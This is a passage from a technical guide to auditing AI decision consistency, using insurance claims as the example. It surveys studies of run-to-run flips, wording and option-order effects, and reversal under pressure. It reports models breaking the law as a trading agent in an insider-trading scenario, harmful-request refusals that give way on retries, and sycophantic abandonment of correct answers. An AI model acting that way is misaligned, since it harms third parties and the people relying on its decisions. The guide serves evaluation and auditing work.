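For claim A's 50 approvals, the bound is 5.8%. Another 250 approvals without a refusal would lower it to 1%. (Park's lower limit of 0.929 for the approval rate implies a slightly higher bound of 7.1%, because it comes from a two-sided interval, with 2.5% on each side.) Whether the extra 250 runs are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong refusal would do. Five runs give a bound of 45%, which is too loose for almost any purpose.

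Fifty runs are enough to show that claim B is marginal, but not whether the model would approve it more often than not. The 95% interval for its approval rate extends from about 40% to 67%. If the true rate is 54%, it would take around 600 runs to expect an interval that excludes 50%. An insurer rarely needs to know which outcome is more common, since a claim that comes out differently in nearly half of runs needs attention either way.

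These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is reasonable when each run makes new random draws. At temperature zero on an idle server, however, all 50 runs may repeat the same calculation. If so, they count as one observation, and the 5.8% bound does not apply.

### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* provides the best direct evidence on repeated refusals. It covers four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B), each given 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five seeds. Depending on the model, the decision varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests.

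Those percentages combine all four temperatures, so some of the changes reflect a change of settings and not a repeat of the same run. With the temperature held fixed, the decision changed across the five seeds for this share of requests:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

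Some of the changes recorded at temperature zero were labelling errors, because the model that sorted the replies sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the sorting model gave mixed labels on 9 of those requests. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero were therefore labelling errors. An auditor can catch such errors by checking whether runs with different recorded decisions have different texts.

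A flip rate also depends on how many times each case is run. A case with a 90/10 split between two decisions shows at least one change in 41% of five-run records and in 88% of twenty-run records. Two studies that find flip rates of 10% and 20% may have tested equally stable models with different numbers of runs.

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three runs per request when runs cover a mix of temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority decision of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95.1% of the time. Both figures are somewhat high because the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs. Three runs work well for finding out what a model usually does, but they are a much weaker test of whether it ever does something else, since they miss the rarer decision in most cases that split 90/10.

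When a model usually refuses harmful requests, the times it complies can matter more than the refusals, because a user can ask again. The study found 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs. For half of these, the expected number of attempts before the first success was two or fewer.

### How much decoder settings matter for factual questions

Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested 18 open models on multiple-choice questions about facts, such as where a historical event took place. They ran the same 1,849 questions under 37 decoder configurations. Twenty of these changed only the seed. The others changed the temperature or limited sampling to the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k) or as many as are needed to reach a given total probability (top-p).

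The largest loss of accuracy was 0.5 points for SOLAR-10.7B and 15.7 points for Ministral-8B. At least 15.7% of Ministral-8B's answers must have changed under that setting, and possibly many more, because an answer that becomes correct cancels one that becomes wrong. These figures are the extremes across all 37 variations, so they don't isolate the effect of a new seed. Chetvergov and colleagues report that agreement between seeds varied strongly from model to model, even where accuracy hardly changed.

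The ranking of the models changed little throughout, and its correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.95. Someone choosing between models could rely on that ranking, but it is little help in predicting whether any one answer would stay the same on a rerun. Steadier models also did not tend to be more accurate. SOLAR-10.7B was among the steadiest and answered only 26% of the questions correctly.

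PROOF includes some fairly recent models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, and the Clef models build on the Qwen3.5 design. The refusal results come from older open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger or commercial models may behave differently. Park gave commercial models the same business dilemmas repeatedly, and Mikaelson and colleagues did the same with gambles on newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. Neither study establishes how consistently those models would decide insurance claims, so an insurer would have to test that on its own cases.

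### What temperature zero hides

Operators who want consistent decisions often set the temperature to zero. This reduces variation between runs, but it can make a nearly even case look stable.

Suppose claim B's 27 approvals and 23 refusals came from a model that answers in a single token at a temperature of 1. The estimated margin is 0.16 nats. With the same scores, the model would approve the claim in about 83% of runs at a temperature of 0.1, and in every run at a temperature of 0, apart from rare numerical differences. Claim B would then have the same record as claim A, with an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, even though the model's preference for approval is as slight as before.

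The low margin still matters, because a restart or a new version of the model could shift the scores by more than 0.16 nats, and every later run of the claim would then end in refusal. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would only have changed the odds somewhat.

If the production system runs at temperature zero, an auditor should test it at that setting, because that is how claimants' decisions are made. A second set of runs at temperature 1 can identify the close cases. These runs matter most for models that reason before they answer, because the single line of reasoning followed at temperature zero may lead to a different decision from most of the sampled runs.

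### What an average hides

Suppose an insurer tests 100 claims and finds an average agreement of 0.975. Every claim could be coming out the same way in 97.5% of runs, which would be a small problem affecting all the claims. The same average would result if 95 claims never changed and the other 5 were even splits. The insurer would then be deciding those five by chance, and it could identify them and send them to a person.

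The refusals look more like the second case. Llama 3.1 8B made the same decision every time on most requests, but its agreement averaged only 0.57 on requests for copyrighted material, compared with 0.99 on requests about self-harm. The exact figures are uncertain because *The Instability of Safety* sorted requests into topics by keyword, and its counts of unstable requests for three topics add up to slightly more than its total for all topics. That discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between copyright and self-harm. The study suggests that models decide less consistently where the limits of acceptable help are unclear, and copyright is a plausible example.

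An insurer should therefore look at the agreement for each claim, starting with the claims where it is lowest, and check whether the unstable ones have something in common. A few runs per claim can still miss unstable claims. If the insurer ran each of 300 claims twice and saw no changes, it could conclude that changes are rare on average, but an evenly split claim would have had a 50% chance of getting the same decision both times.

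## Changing the wording, the order of options and the format

An auditor can test whether a decision depends on the wording, the order of options or the format by changing one of these and checking whether the decision changes. Repeating the same prompt can't show this, because these details stay the same in every run. For example, a model might approve a claim in 50 out of 50 runs only because the form lists "approve" before "refuse".

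### The procedure

1. Choose the changes. List the ways in which the same case could reach the model in production, such as with the options in another order, the record in another layout or the instructions in other words. Fix the list before seeing any results.
2. Verify that each altered version keeps every fact the decision depends on.
3. Run the original and the altered versions with the same settings, making one change at a time. Run the original again alongside the altered versions, so that a busy server or a software update affects both.
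4. Compare the flip rate for each type of change with the noise floor.
5. Record the direction of the flips, because a change that turns only approvals into refusals does more harm than one that moves a few claims each way.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Layout changes allow the strictest check that the content has stayed the same. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, rewrote tables as lists, sentences and several data formats, and confirmed that they could recover every cell and heading of the original from each version. Shuffling a table's rows can still make a statement about its "first" entry false, so they left such statements out of their analysis of table layout.

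Free text has no mechanical check of this kind, so people usually read a sample. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a language model to write altered versions of personal dilemmas, and two reviewers read 100 of them. Both reviewers found the central conflict intact every time, and 94% of the versions passed all five of their checks. With no failures in 100 versions, the true rate of altered conflicts could still be as high as about 3%, by the $3/n$ rule. Some of the supposedly trivial edits also look questionable. One deleted the narrator's height and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

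Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionRobust* that misleading edits could overturn 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions. The share fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other models still found the correct answer.

A model that writes paraphrases can change the original meaning, and a second model that checks them can miss the change. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, therefore used fixed templates as well as paraphrases. The templates add neutral words around the original sentence, and no model helped write or approve them.

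### Subtracting the noise floor

Some decisions would have changed even if the auditor had sent the same text again. The effect of an alteration is therefore its flip rate minus the noise floor:

$$\text{excess} = \text{flip rate after the change} - \text{flip rate on identical repeats}$$

The rate of change under rewording and the noise floor have to be counted the same way. If a case counts as changed when any of ten rewrites flips it, the noise floor has to come from ten repeats of the original prompt, because one repeat has far fewer chances to differ.

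Detecting a small effect of rewording takes many cases. Suppose an insurer tests 300 claims and finds that 4% of the decisions change when the same prompt is repeated and 7% change when it is reworded. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, so rewording may have had no effect.

Subtraction also works poorly on borderline cases. Let $p$ be the chance that the model approves the original case and $p'$ the chance that it approves the altered one. If the auditor compares each new run with a single earlier run of the original, the expected excess is

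$$(2p - 1)(p - p')$$

If the model always approves a claim, $p$ is 1 and the excess is the full drop in the approval rate. But suppose a rewording lowers claim B's approval rate from $p = 0.54$ to 0.20. Two runs of the original disagree 49.7% of the time, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the reworded claim 52.4% of the time. The excess is only 2.7 points, although the approval rate has fallen by 34 points. When the model's decision on a claim already varies between runs, an auditor should compare the approval rates directly.

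### The order of options and the layout of a record

Zhang and colleagues measured both the noise floor and the effect of each rewrite on the same cases. They tested four decision models and three general language models on three tasks: classifying rows of data, checking claims against tables, and spotting anomalous samples. One of the decision models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, is a service OpenAI built on its language model GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the share of 3,481 row classifications that changed.

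| Model | Same request again | Options reversed | Row rewritten as a JSON object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 4.7% | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Clef (decision model) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Kev-27B (decision model) | 0.6% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 13.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.5% |

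GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the same answer every time it received the same request, but when the options were reversed it changed 23% of its classifications, 12% of its verdicts on claims about tables and 22% of its anomaly decisions. GPT-6 Luna itself changed 13.7% of its classifications when the options were reversed, but it also changed 13.3% when the same request was repeated, so the reversal added only 0.4 percentage points.

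Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the flips in GPT-6 Luna Decisions went to the option that reordering had put first. With two options, such a flip means the model chose the first one both times. Even among classifications with a probability of at least 0.8, 14% flipped. If an insurer used such a model and a software update swapped two lines on its form, many claims could change outcome, mostly in the same direction.

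The order of options on the form doesn't affect Clef because its software sorts them before the model receives them, although the model could still favour whichever option sorts first. However, when the researchers sent the decision models 16 rows at a time, each as a separate question, shuffling the questions changed 14.9% of Clef's classifications. The other three decision models' classifications changed no more than they did on identical repeats. With a model like Clef, a claimant's result could depend on where her claim was in the batch.

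When Zhang and colleagues turned the bare values of each row into sentences, a labelled list, a Markdown table or a JSON object, 12–21% of classifications changed, and reordering the columns changed 15–23%. Depending on the model, 32–43% of rows were classified differently under at least one of six such rewrites. Overall scores moved much less, by under one point for some models and up to seven for others, because the changes corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

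Decision models return a probability with each decision, and this was a good guide to which decisions would change. Zhang and colleagues took the quarter of each model's decisions with the highest probabilities. Rewriting the table changed at most 5% of these, except for GPT-6 Luna Decisions on claims about tables, where it changed 15.5%. The confidence that a language model states in its written answer can be useless for this purpose. Among the quarter of table claims on which Qwen3.8-27B stated the highest confidence, 29% of verdicts changed under some rewrite, compared with 27% of all its verdicts.

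A high probability was a weaker sign that a decision was correct. Depending on the decision model, 17–23% of classifications and anomaly decisions were wrong and did not change under any rewrite of the table.

### Moral dilemmas told in different ways

Layout and option order are easy to test because they contain no facts about the case. The wording of a story is harder to separate from its content. The largest test of wording covered here is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2025 or earlier, judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or whether more information was needed.

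Each post also had 11 altered versions, which gave 129,156 judgments in addition to the 35,268 of the originals. Three alterations were surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view, and the other six added a short remark meant to shift the blame. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the majority verdict from three runs of the original.

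| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Reported noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits stayed largely within the noise floor, while those of changes in viewpoint clearly exceeded it. The conclusion about viewpoint seems safe, but the one about surface edits is more doubtful because their noise floor and flip rate measure different things.

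The reported floor of 8.3% is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the original did not all agree, but the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits compares one new run with the majority of those three. If a second verdict occurs once in every 100 runs, three runs disagree about 3% of the time, while a further run differs from their majority only about 1% of the time. For an evenly split dilemma, the figures are 75% and 50%. A comparable floor would therefore be one-third to two-thirds of 8.3%, or about 2.8–5.5%, assuming that each unstable dilemma gets only two different verdicts. The flip rate is above that range, so the surface edits probably did change some verdicts, although not many.

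The study also changed the instructions without changing the dilemma. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input where an operator normally sets the rules, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the same prompt was repeated, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved.

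These rates are not directly comparable with the 24.3% for point of view. They come from only 100 unaltered posts, 25 for each of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller set has a larger share of fragile cases and probably a higher noise floor.

Removing the instructions and the list of verdicts changed 55% of the outcomes, but a second model then had to infer each verdict from free text. When two people sorted a sample of these answers, they agreed on only 66%. Some of the changed outcomes may therefore come from disagreement about how to read an answer.

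The number of possible verdicts also affects the flip rate. A move from "the narrator is at fault" to "both are at fault" counts as a flip, although the narrator bears some blame in either case. Across all 11 alterations, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, so the flip rate on that simpler question was about 7%. An insurer that sorts claims into "approve", "refuse" and "ask for documents" should likewise report separately how many flips change whether the claimant gets paid.

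### When a flip is reasonable

Changing the viewpoint of an account may change the evidence it gives the reader. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that viewpoint can affect how deliberate an act seems, or how close the reader feels to the people involved. A reader could also reasonably discount a first-person account as self-serving, while a third-person version doesn't show that one of the parties wrote it. Some of the flips may therefore be sensible responses to real differences between the texts.

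The change of narrator probably doesn't explain most of the flipped verdicts. One of the two changes of viewpoint kept the story in the first person and mainly removed the forum's vocabulary, so that "AITA for saying…" became "Am I at fault for saying…". It flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, which also removed the vocabulary. If the effects simply add up, the change of narrator accounts for only about 6 percentage points.

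The direction of the flips also suggests that the models were not discounting self-serving narrators. In the third-person version, they blamed a single party less often, whichever party it was, and more often blamed both sides or neither. If they had been discounting such narrators, they should instead have blamed the narrator less, because nothing in that version marks the account as the narrator's own.

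The objection can still apply to the forum's vocabulary, since a model may infer from it which community's standards to use. The flips would then show that the model judges by different standards in different settings. That could be appropriate for moral advice, but it would be hard to defend for an insurer that applies one policy to everyone.

Some of the six added remarks are clearer examples of evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a fact about the narrator's conduct, so a verdict that changes in response may be a better one. Remarks of this kind changed 10.8% of verdicts overall, which therefore can't be read as an error rate. Other remarks, such as a claim that everyone supports the narrator, are closer to the social pressure that an effort-intensive decision should withstand.

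One practical standard is whether the operator could defend the difference to the person affected. An insurer could explain a refusal that followed from an earlier claim for the same damage. It could hardly explain one that followed from the claimant's daughter having written the letter for her. Applied to insurance claims, the standard gives roughly these answers:

| Change | Could it carry evidence? | How to treat a flip |
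|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" listed before "approve" | No | As a fault |
| The same record in another layout | No, if every field survives | As a fault |
| Spelling mistakes | Only if they make a fact unclear | As a fault, once a reader confirms the facts are clear |
| A relative writes on the claimant's behalf | Sometimes, if the relative did not see the events | Review whether the policy makes this relevant |
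| A sentence about an earlier claim | Yes | Judge whether the new decision is right |

When it is unclear whether a change should affect the decision, the insurer can show experienced claims handlers both versions side by side and ask them. Giving each version to a different handler is a weaker check, because wording influences people too.

### Borderline and clear cases

If the margin argument is right, harmless changes should mostly flip cases that were already close. Rhodes tested a version of this by asking four older models to sort rules into those that need only a fixed check, such as a duty to keep logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as a duty to make an "adequate" disclosure. A rule counted as clear if all four models put it in the same group, and as borderline if they disagreed.

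With the fixed templates, Claude Opus gave contradictory answers on 33% of the borderline rules and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. The results for the other two models do not support the prediction. The rates were 13% and 10% for Claude Sonnet, and 20% and 27% for Llama-3.1-70B. With 172 borderline rules and 60 clear ones, Llama's higher rate on clear rules could easily be due to chance.

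Noise explains little of the gap for Opus and GPT-4o. Months later, Rhodes ran the original prompts again and got the same label 99.0% of the time from Opus and 97.2% of the time from GPT-4o. (A floor strictly comparable with the template test would be somewhat higher, because each rule appeared in several templates and the repeat gave it only one chance to change.)

The type of rewording also mattered. GPT-4o flipped on 15% of the borderline rules when another model paraphrased them, and on 44% with the templates. Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, flipping on 25% with paraphrases and 13% with templates. An auditor who tries only one type of rewording can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which model is steadier.

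Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how closely balanced each dilemma was by running 200 dilemmas 15 times each and calculating normalised entropy. Dilemmas with higher entropy flipped more often. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between entropy and flip rate, but the body gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The lower figures are better to use because they were calculated with entropy from 14 runs and flips counted against the remaining run, so no run contributed to both measures.

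Even these figures don't show that altered wording has more effect on close cases. The fitted curves predict flip rates of 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. A dilemma that splits 65 to 35 between two verdicts has an entropy of about 0.4, and two runs of its unchanged text would disagree 45.5% of the time, so ordinary noise could account for most or all of the flips at that level. At an entropy of 0.05, identical runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so most of the flips there must come from the alterations. Entropy is still useful for finding decisions that are likely to change, whatever the cause.

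Wording can greatly change how often a model makes a particular decision, as tests with an insider-trading scenario show. Seven models from 2025 or earlier each played a trading agent that could use illegal inside information to save its company from bankruptcy. They were tested on the original scenario and 36 variations, with 300 runs of each. The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused in every run. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43% of runs when the company was named Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was named Phoenix Asset Management. With this many runs, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 percentage points.

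Some of the rewordings also changed small details, such as the size of a loss, so changing the company name is a better test of the effect of wording. Across all the variations, three models had no violations under one wording and violation rates between 70% and 88% under another. An auditor who sees 300 refusals in a row can normally conclude that the violation rate is below about 1%, but only for the wording tested.

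### Are newer models steadier?

Most of these results come from older models, and on one simple task the newest ones are much steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble on 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or separately. They also wrote 37 rewordings with the same content and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should not matter. For each version they located the switch point, the sure amount at which the model stops gambling. The table shows how many tokens the switch point moved. For the rewordings and extra sentences, it leaves out the most variable fifth of the results.

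| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Extra sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other three models, but this must be a mistake. The numbers measure variation, so larger ones mean less stability, and the paper later calls the other three near-perfectly stable.

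Opus 5's switch point had a spread of 0.312 tokens when nothing changed. If the altered versions were measured with the same number of runs, the middle 80% of 37 such measurements would span about 0.8 tokens by chance. The effects of rewording and of extra sentences are barely larger than that. Two such measurements typically differ by about 0.35 tokens, so the order of the options and the joint presentation probably had real effects. Even these would change only the choices where the sure amount was within a token or two of the switch point.

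The researchers also tested fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Stability generally improved with each generation, with some exceptions around GPT-5.4, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. The switch point of the full-size models also rose, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, and a model that chooses it over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a measured switch point of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 therefore chooses as if only the average payoff mattered.

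Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the two trends have the same cause. A model that works out each option's average payoff and picks the larger will give the same answer however the question is worded. As evidence, they found that earlier models came closer to the average payoff when the format made the calculation easier, by showing all the amounts together or by asking for reasoning before the answer.

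Further tests with realistic scenarios complicated the explanation. In some scenarios, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models avoided the gamble in these scenarios even when its average payoff was higher, yet their switch points moved by only 0.01–0.06 on a normalised scale. In other scenarios, a low result meant less of something, such as revenue, and the model had to decide how much that mattered. Switch points there moved by 0.15–0.24. The researchers therefore tentatively propose that a decision is stable when the situation points to one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise the average. The comparison used three scenarios of each kind.

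GPT-5.6 Sol also departed from the average payoff when the stakes were high. It was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10, but for gambles worth $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the average payoff. It may therefore be less steady in other decisions than it was with tokens.

If the proposal is right, a model handling an insurer's claims should decide more steadily whether a policy had lapsed before an accident than whether the driver took reasonable care. The insurer could test this by rewording claims of both kinds and comparing the excess flip rates. It could also write a more explicit rule for "reasonable care", but a model may apply a badly written rule just as steadily as a good one. In Rhodes's study, adding a decision procedure and worked examples made the four models unanimous on 71 rules where they had previously disagreed, but their shared answer was correct on only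 58% of them.

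## Measuring how much pressure reverses a decision

Claims A and C look the same under repeated runs and harmless rewording. To tell them apart, an auditor has to push for the opposite decision, starting with pushes that take little effort and moving on to ones that take more. The effort to reverse is the effort required by the easiest push that works.

### The procedure

1. Choose the pushes from those that people could make in production. They usually include a bare objection, an argument for the other decision, a change in the business context (such as a budget shortfall) and the same push repeated over several turns. Fix the wording in advance and use it for every case.
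2. State what each push costs. Give its length, the number of turns, the knowledge it takes and who is in a position to make it.
3. Run a control in which someone asks the model to decide again without pushing.
4. Test each push in a new session, several times, from the same case and the same first decision.
5. Record the cheapest push after which most runs end in the other decision. Also record any cheaper push that changes clearly more runs than the control does.
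6. If no push reverses the decision, record that its effort to reverse is greater than anything tested.

The control in step 3 matters because some decisions change when the model has to answer twice, even without pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback. The control was the same conversation without that line. In one part of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers in the control.

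They also found that pressure made the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions. An insurer that always asks "Should we pay this claim?" could mistake this bias for a reversed decision, so it should ask "Should we refuse this claim?" in half of the runs.

### The procedure applied to claim C

The model approves claim C, so the pressure has to come from someone who wants a refusal, such as a manager worried about costs. Suppose the insurer gets these results:

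| Push | Cost | Approvals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model decides again) | Nothing | 50 |
| A bare objection | One sentence, from anyone in the conversation | 50 |
| A notice that the department is over budget | One sentence, from staff only | 48 |
| An argument that a policy exclusion applies | 100 words and a reading of the policy | 41 |
| The same argument pressed over four turns | Four messages and about 20 minutes | 9 |

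The measured effort to reverse claim C is four turns of argument, but the true figure could be two or three, which the insurer didn't test. The single argument also produced 9 refusals, so someone who can start over several times may not need the longer conversation.

The different kinds of pressure can't be ranked by effort on a single scale. The budget notice is the shortest text after the bare objection, but a claimant or an outside party can't add it. An insurer should therefore report the least effort needed to reverse a decision separately for staff and for outsiders.

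### Decisions that never reverse

Claim A survives every push in the table, so we know only that its effort to reverse exceeds four turns of that argument. Statisticians call such a result right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and two recent papers use their methods. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and treats those that never reach the event of interest as censored at step 20. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the methods to 36,951 conversation turns from nine models, and analyzes whether a model fails separately from when it fails.

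Suppose an insurer tests a model by arguing against ten of its approvals for up to ten turns each. Four reverse, at turns 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the other six hold. The average over the four that reversed is 4 turns, which makes the model's decisions look much easier to reverse than they are. Counting the other six as 10 gives 7.6, but this is only the average number of turns survived within the ten-turn limit. A better summary is the share of decisions not yet reversed after each turn, which ends at 60%, along with the median effort to reverse, which is more than ten turns.

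The number of pushes a study tests can change its conclusion. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) repeated the same pressure for ten rounds after GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had made a correct clinical decision. The model typically first changed its decision between rounds 4 and 6. A test with three pushes, like the one in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), would have missed most of these changes.

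The clinical results also show why the auditor should continue testing after the first change. Bare disagreement reversed the most decisions (22.7%), but on average they differed from the original answer for only about one round. Naming a specific wrong answer reversed fewer decisions, but those changes lasted longer and led to the lowest final accuracy (84.1%). A brief reversal can do harm if the insurer's software acts on every answer as it arrives, but only the last decision matters if the software acts when the conversation closes.

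### Park's reversal threshold

A full series of pushes takes time, so a figure calculated from repeated runs alone would be convenient. Park derives one from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $p$ be the baseline probability of the option the model favours, and $q$ its probability under pressure. The divergence between them, weighted here by the probabilities after the change, is

$$d(q \,\|\, p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

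It is zero when $q = p$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. The decision reverses once $q$ falls below one half, so the smallest change that can bring about a reversal takes $q$ to the boundary at 1/2:

$$d\left(\tfrac12 \,\Big\|\, p\right) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2p} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)} = -\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

This gives 0.51 nats at a baseline of 0.90, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. For claim B, whose baseline is 0.54, it gives 0.003.

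The threshold measures how far the model's behaviour has to change, not how much effort a person needs to change it, since one sentence might move a decision by 3 nats and a ten-page letter might not move it at all. With two options, the threshold is the margin in another form, so it gives no extra information about how the model responds to arguments. Claims A and C were each approved in 50 of 50 runs, so both get a threshold of at least 0.664 nats (from Park's lower limit of 0.929 for such a record), although only one of the decisions reverses under pressure.

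To predict a reversal, Park also needs the "deviation budget", the largest change in behaviour that the model's training allows in that context. A decision can reverse only if the budget is at least as large as the threshold. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can observe the budget, and Park infers it from whether reversals happen.

### Park's business dilemmas

Park tested the idea on the business dilemmas described earlier, again with 50 samples under each kind of pressure. The experiment included the two commercial models, and also Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, which trains a model to follow instructions and respect values such as safety and honesty. A reversal counted only if the model had initially favoured the cautious option.

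| Model | Dilemmas where the cautious option led | Its average share in those dilemmas | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 0.58 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 0.92 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 of 60 |

The reversal rate fell from 67% to 9% after alignment training, but much of that drop comes from the trained model starting further from the boundary. Park concludes that training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation, yet pressure still lowered the average share of the cautious option by 10 percentage points after training (from 0.92 to 0.82), compared with 15 points before it (from 0.58 to 0.43). The trained model usually started too far from the boundary for a shift of that size to reverse its decision.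 Some of the untrained model's reversals also came from tiny shifts. In a dilemma about a promotion shortlist, competitive pressure reduced the cautious choices from 26 of 50 to 24, a difference that random sampling could easily produce.

The trained Llama's decisions reversed more often on dilemmas with lower thresholds, as expected. Four of the ten dilemmas with thresholds below 1 nat reversed under at least one kind of pressure, and none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat did. If thresholds were unrelated to reversals, all four reversals would fall in the lower group by chance about 5% of the time.

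The threshold did not distinguish between the two commercial models. Both had perfect baseline records and therefore the same threshold, but GPT-5 mini reversed its decisions fifteen times as often as the other. One dilemma asked whether a form should require customers to fill in a field that the company did not need. GPT-5 mini made the field optional in all 50 baseline runs, and did the same in all 50 runs under shareholder pressure and all 50 under the threat of bankruptcy. When told in one sentence that competitors had chosen to require the field and were gaining an advantage, it required the field in all 50 runs. No pressure reversed any of the model's eight decisions about physical safety and honesty.

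### Does a confident decision resist pressure?

Other studies suggest that baseline confidence helps against mild pressure but much less against strong pressure. Huang and Zhang gave each model 240 short moral stories and asked for a verdict on each story 21 times. They then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Across ten of the models, this opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the original 21 verdicts were split than when they all agreed.

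The opinion also changed unanimous verdicts, including 17.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's, over and above the control. Because most stories produced unanimous verdicts, changes to these verdicts made up about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most.

Under stronger pressure, a model's initial confidence only weakly predicted whether it would keep its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) placed a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Even when the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.99, it switched in 52–70% of cases. Given one answer that flipped and one that held, initial confidence would identify which was which about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer can therefore use the threshold to decide which claims to test first, but a high value doesn't justify skipping the test.

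### Arguments for a wrong answer

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of argument alone. The researchers took 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and had models write arguments of 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences for the wrong options. In a new session, a model answered the question. If it was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They avoided phrases such as "I think you're wrong" so that the model would respond to the argument rather than to a person's displeasure.

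The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. In a second version, the prompt presented the argument as one the model had written in an earlier session.

| Model | Argument with no author | Argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
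| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |

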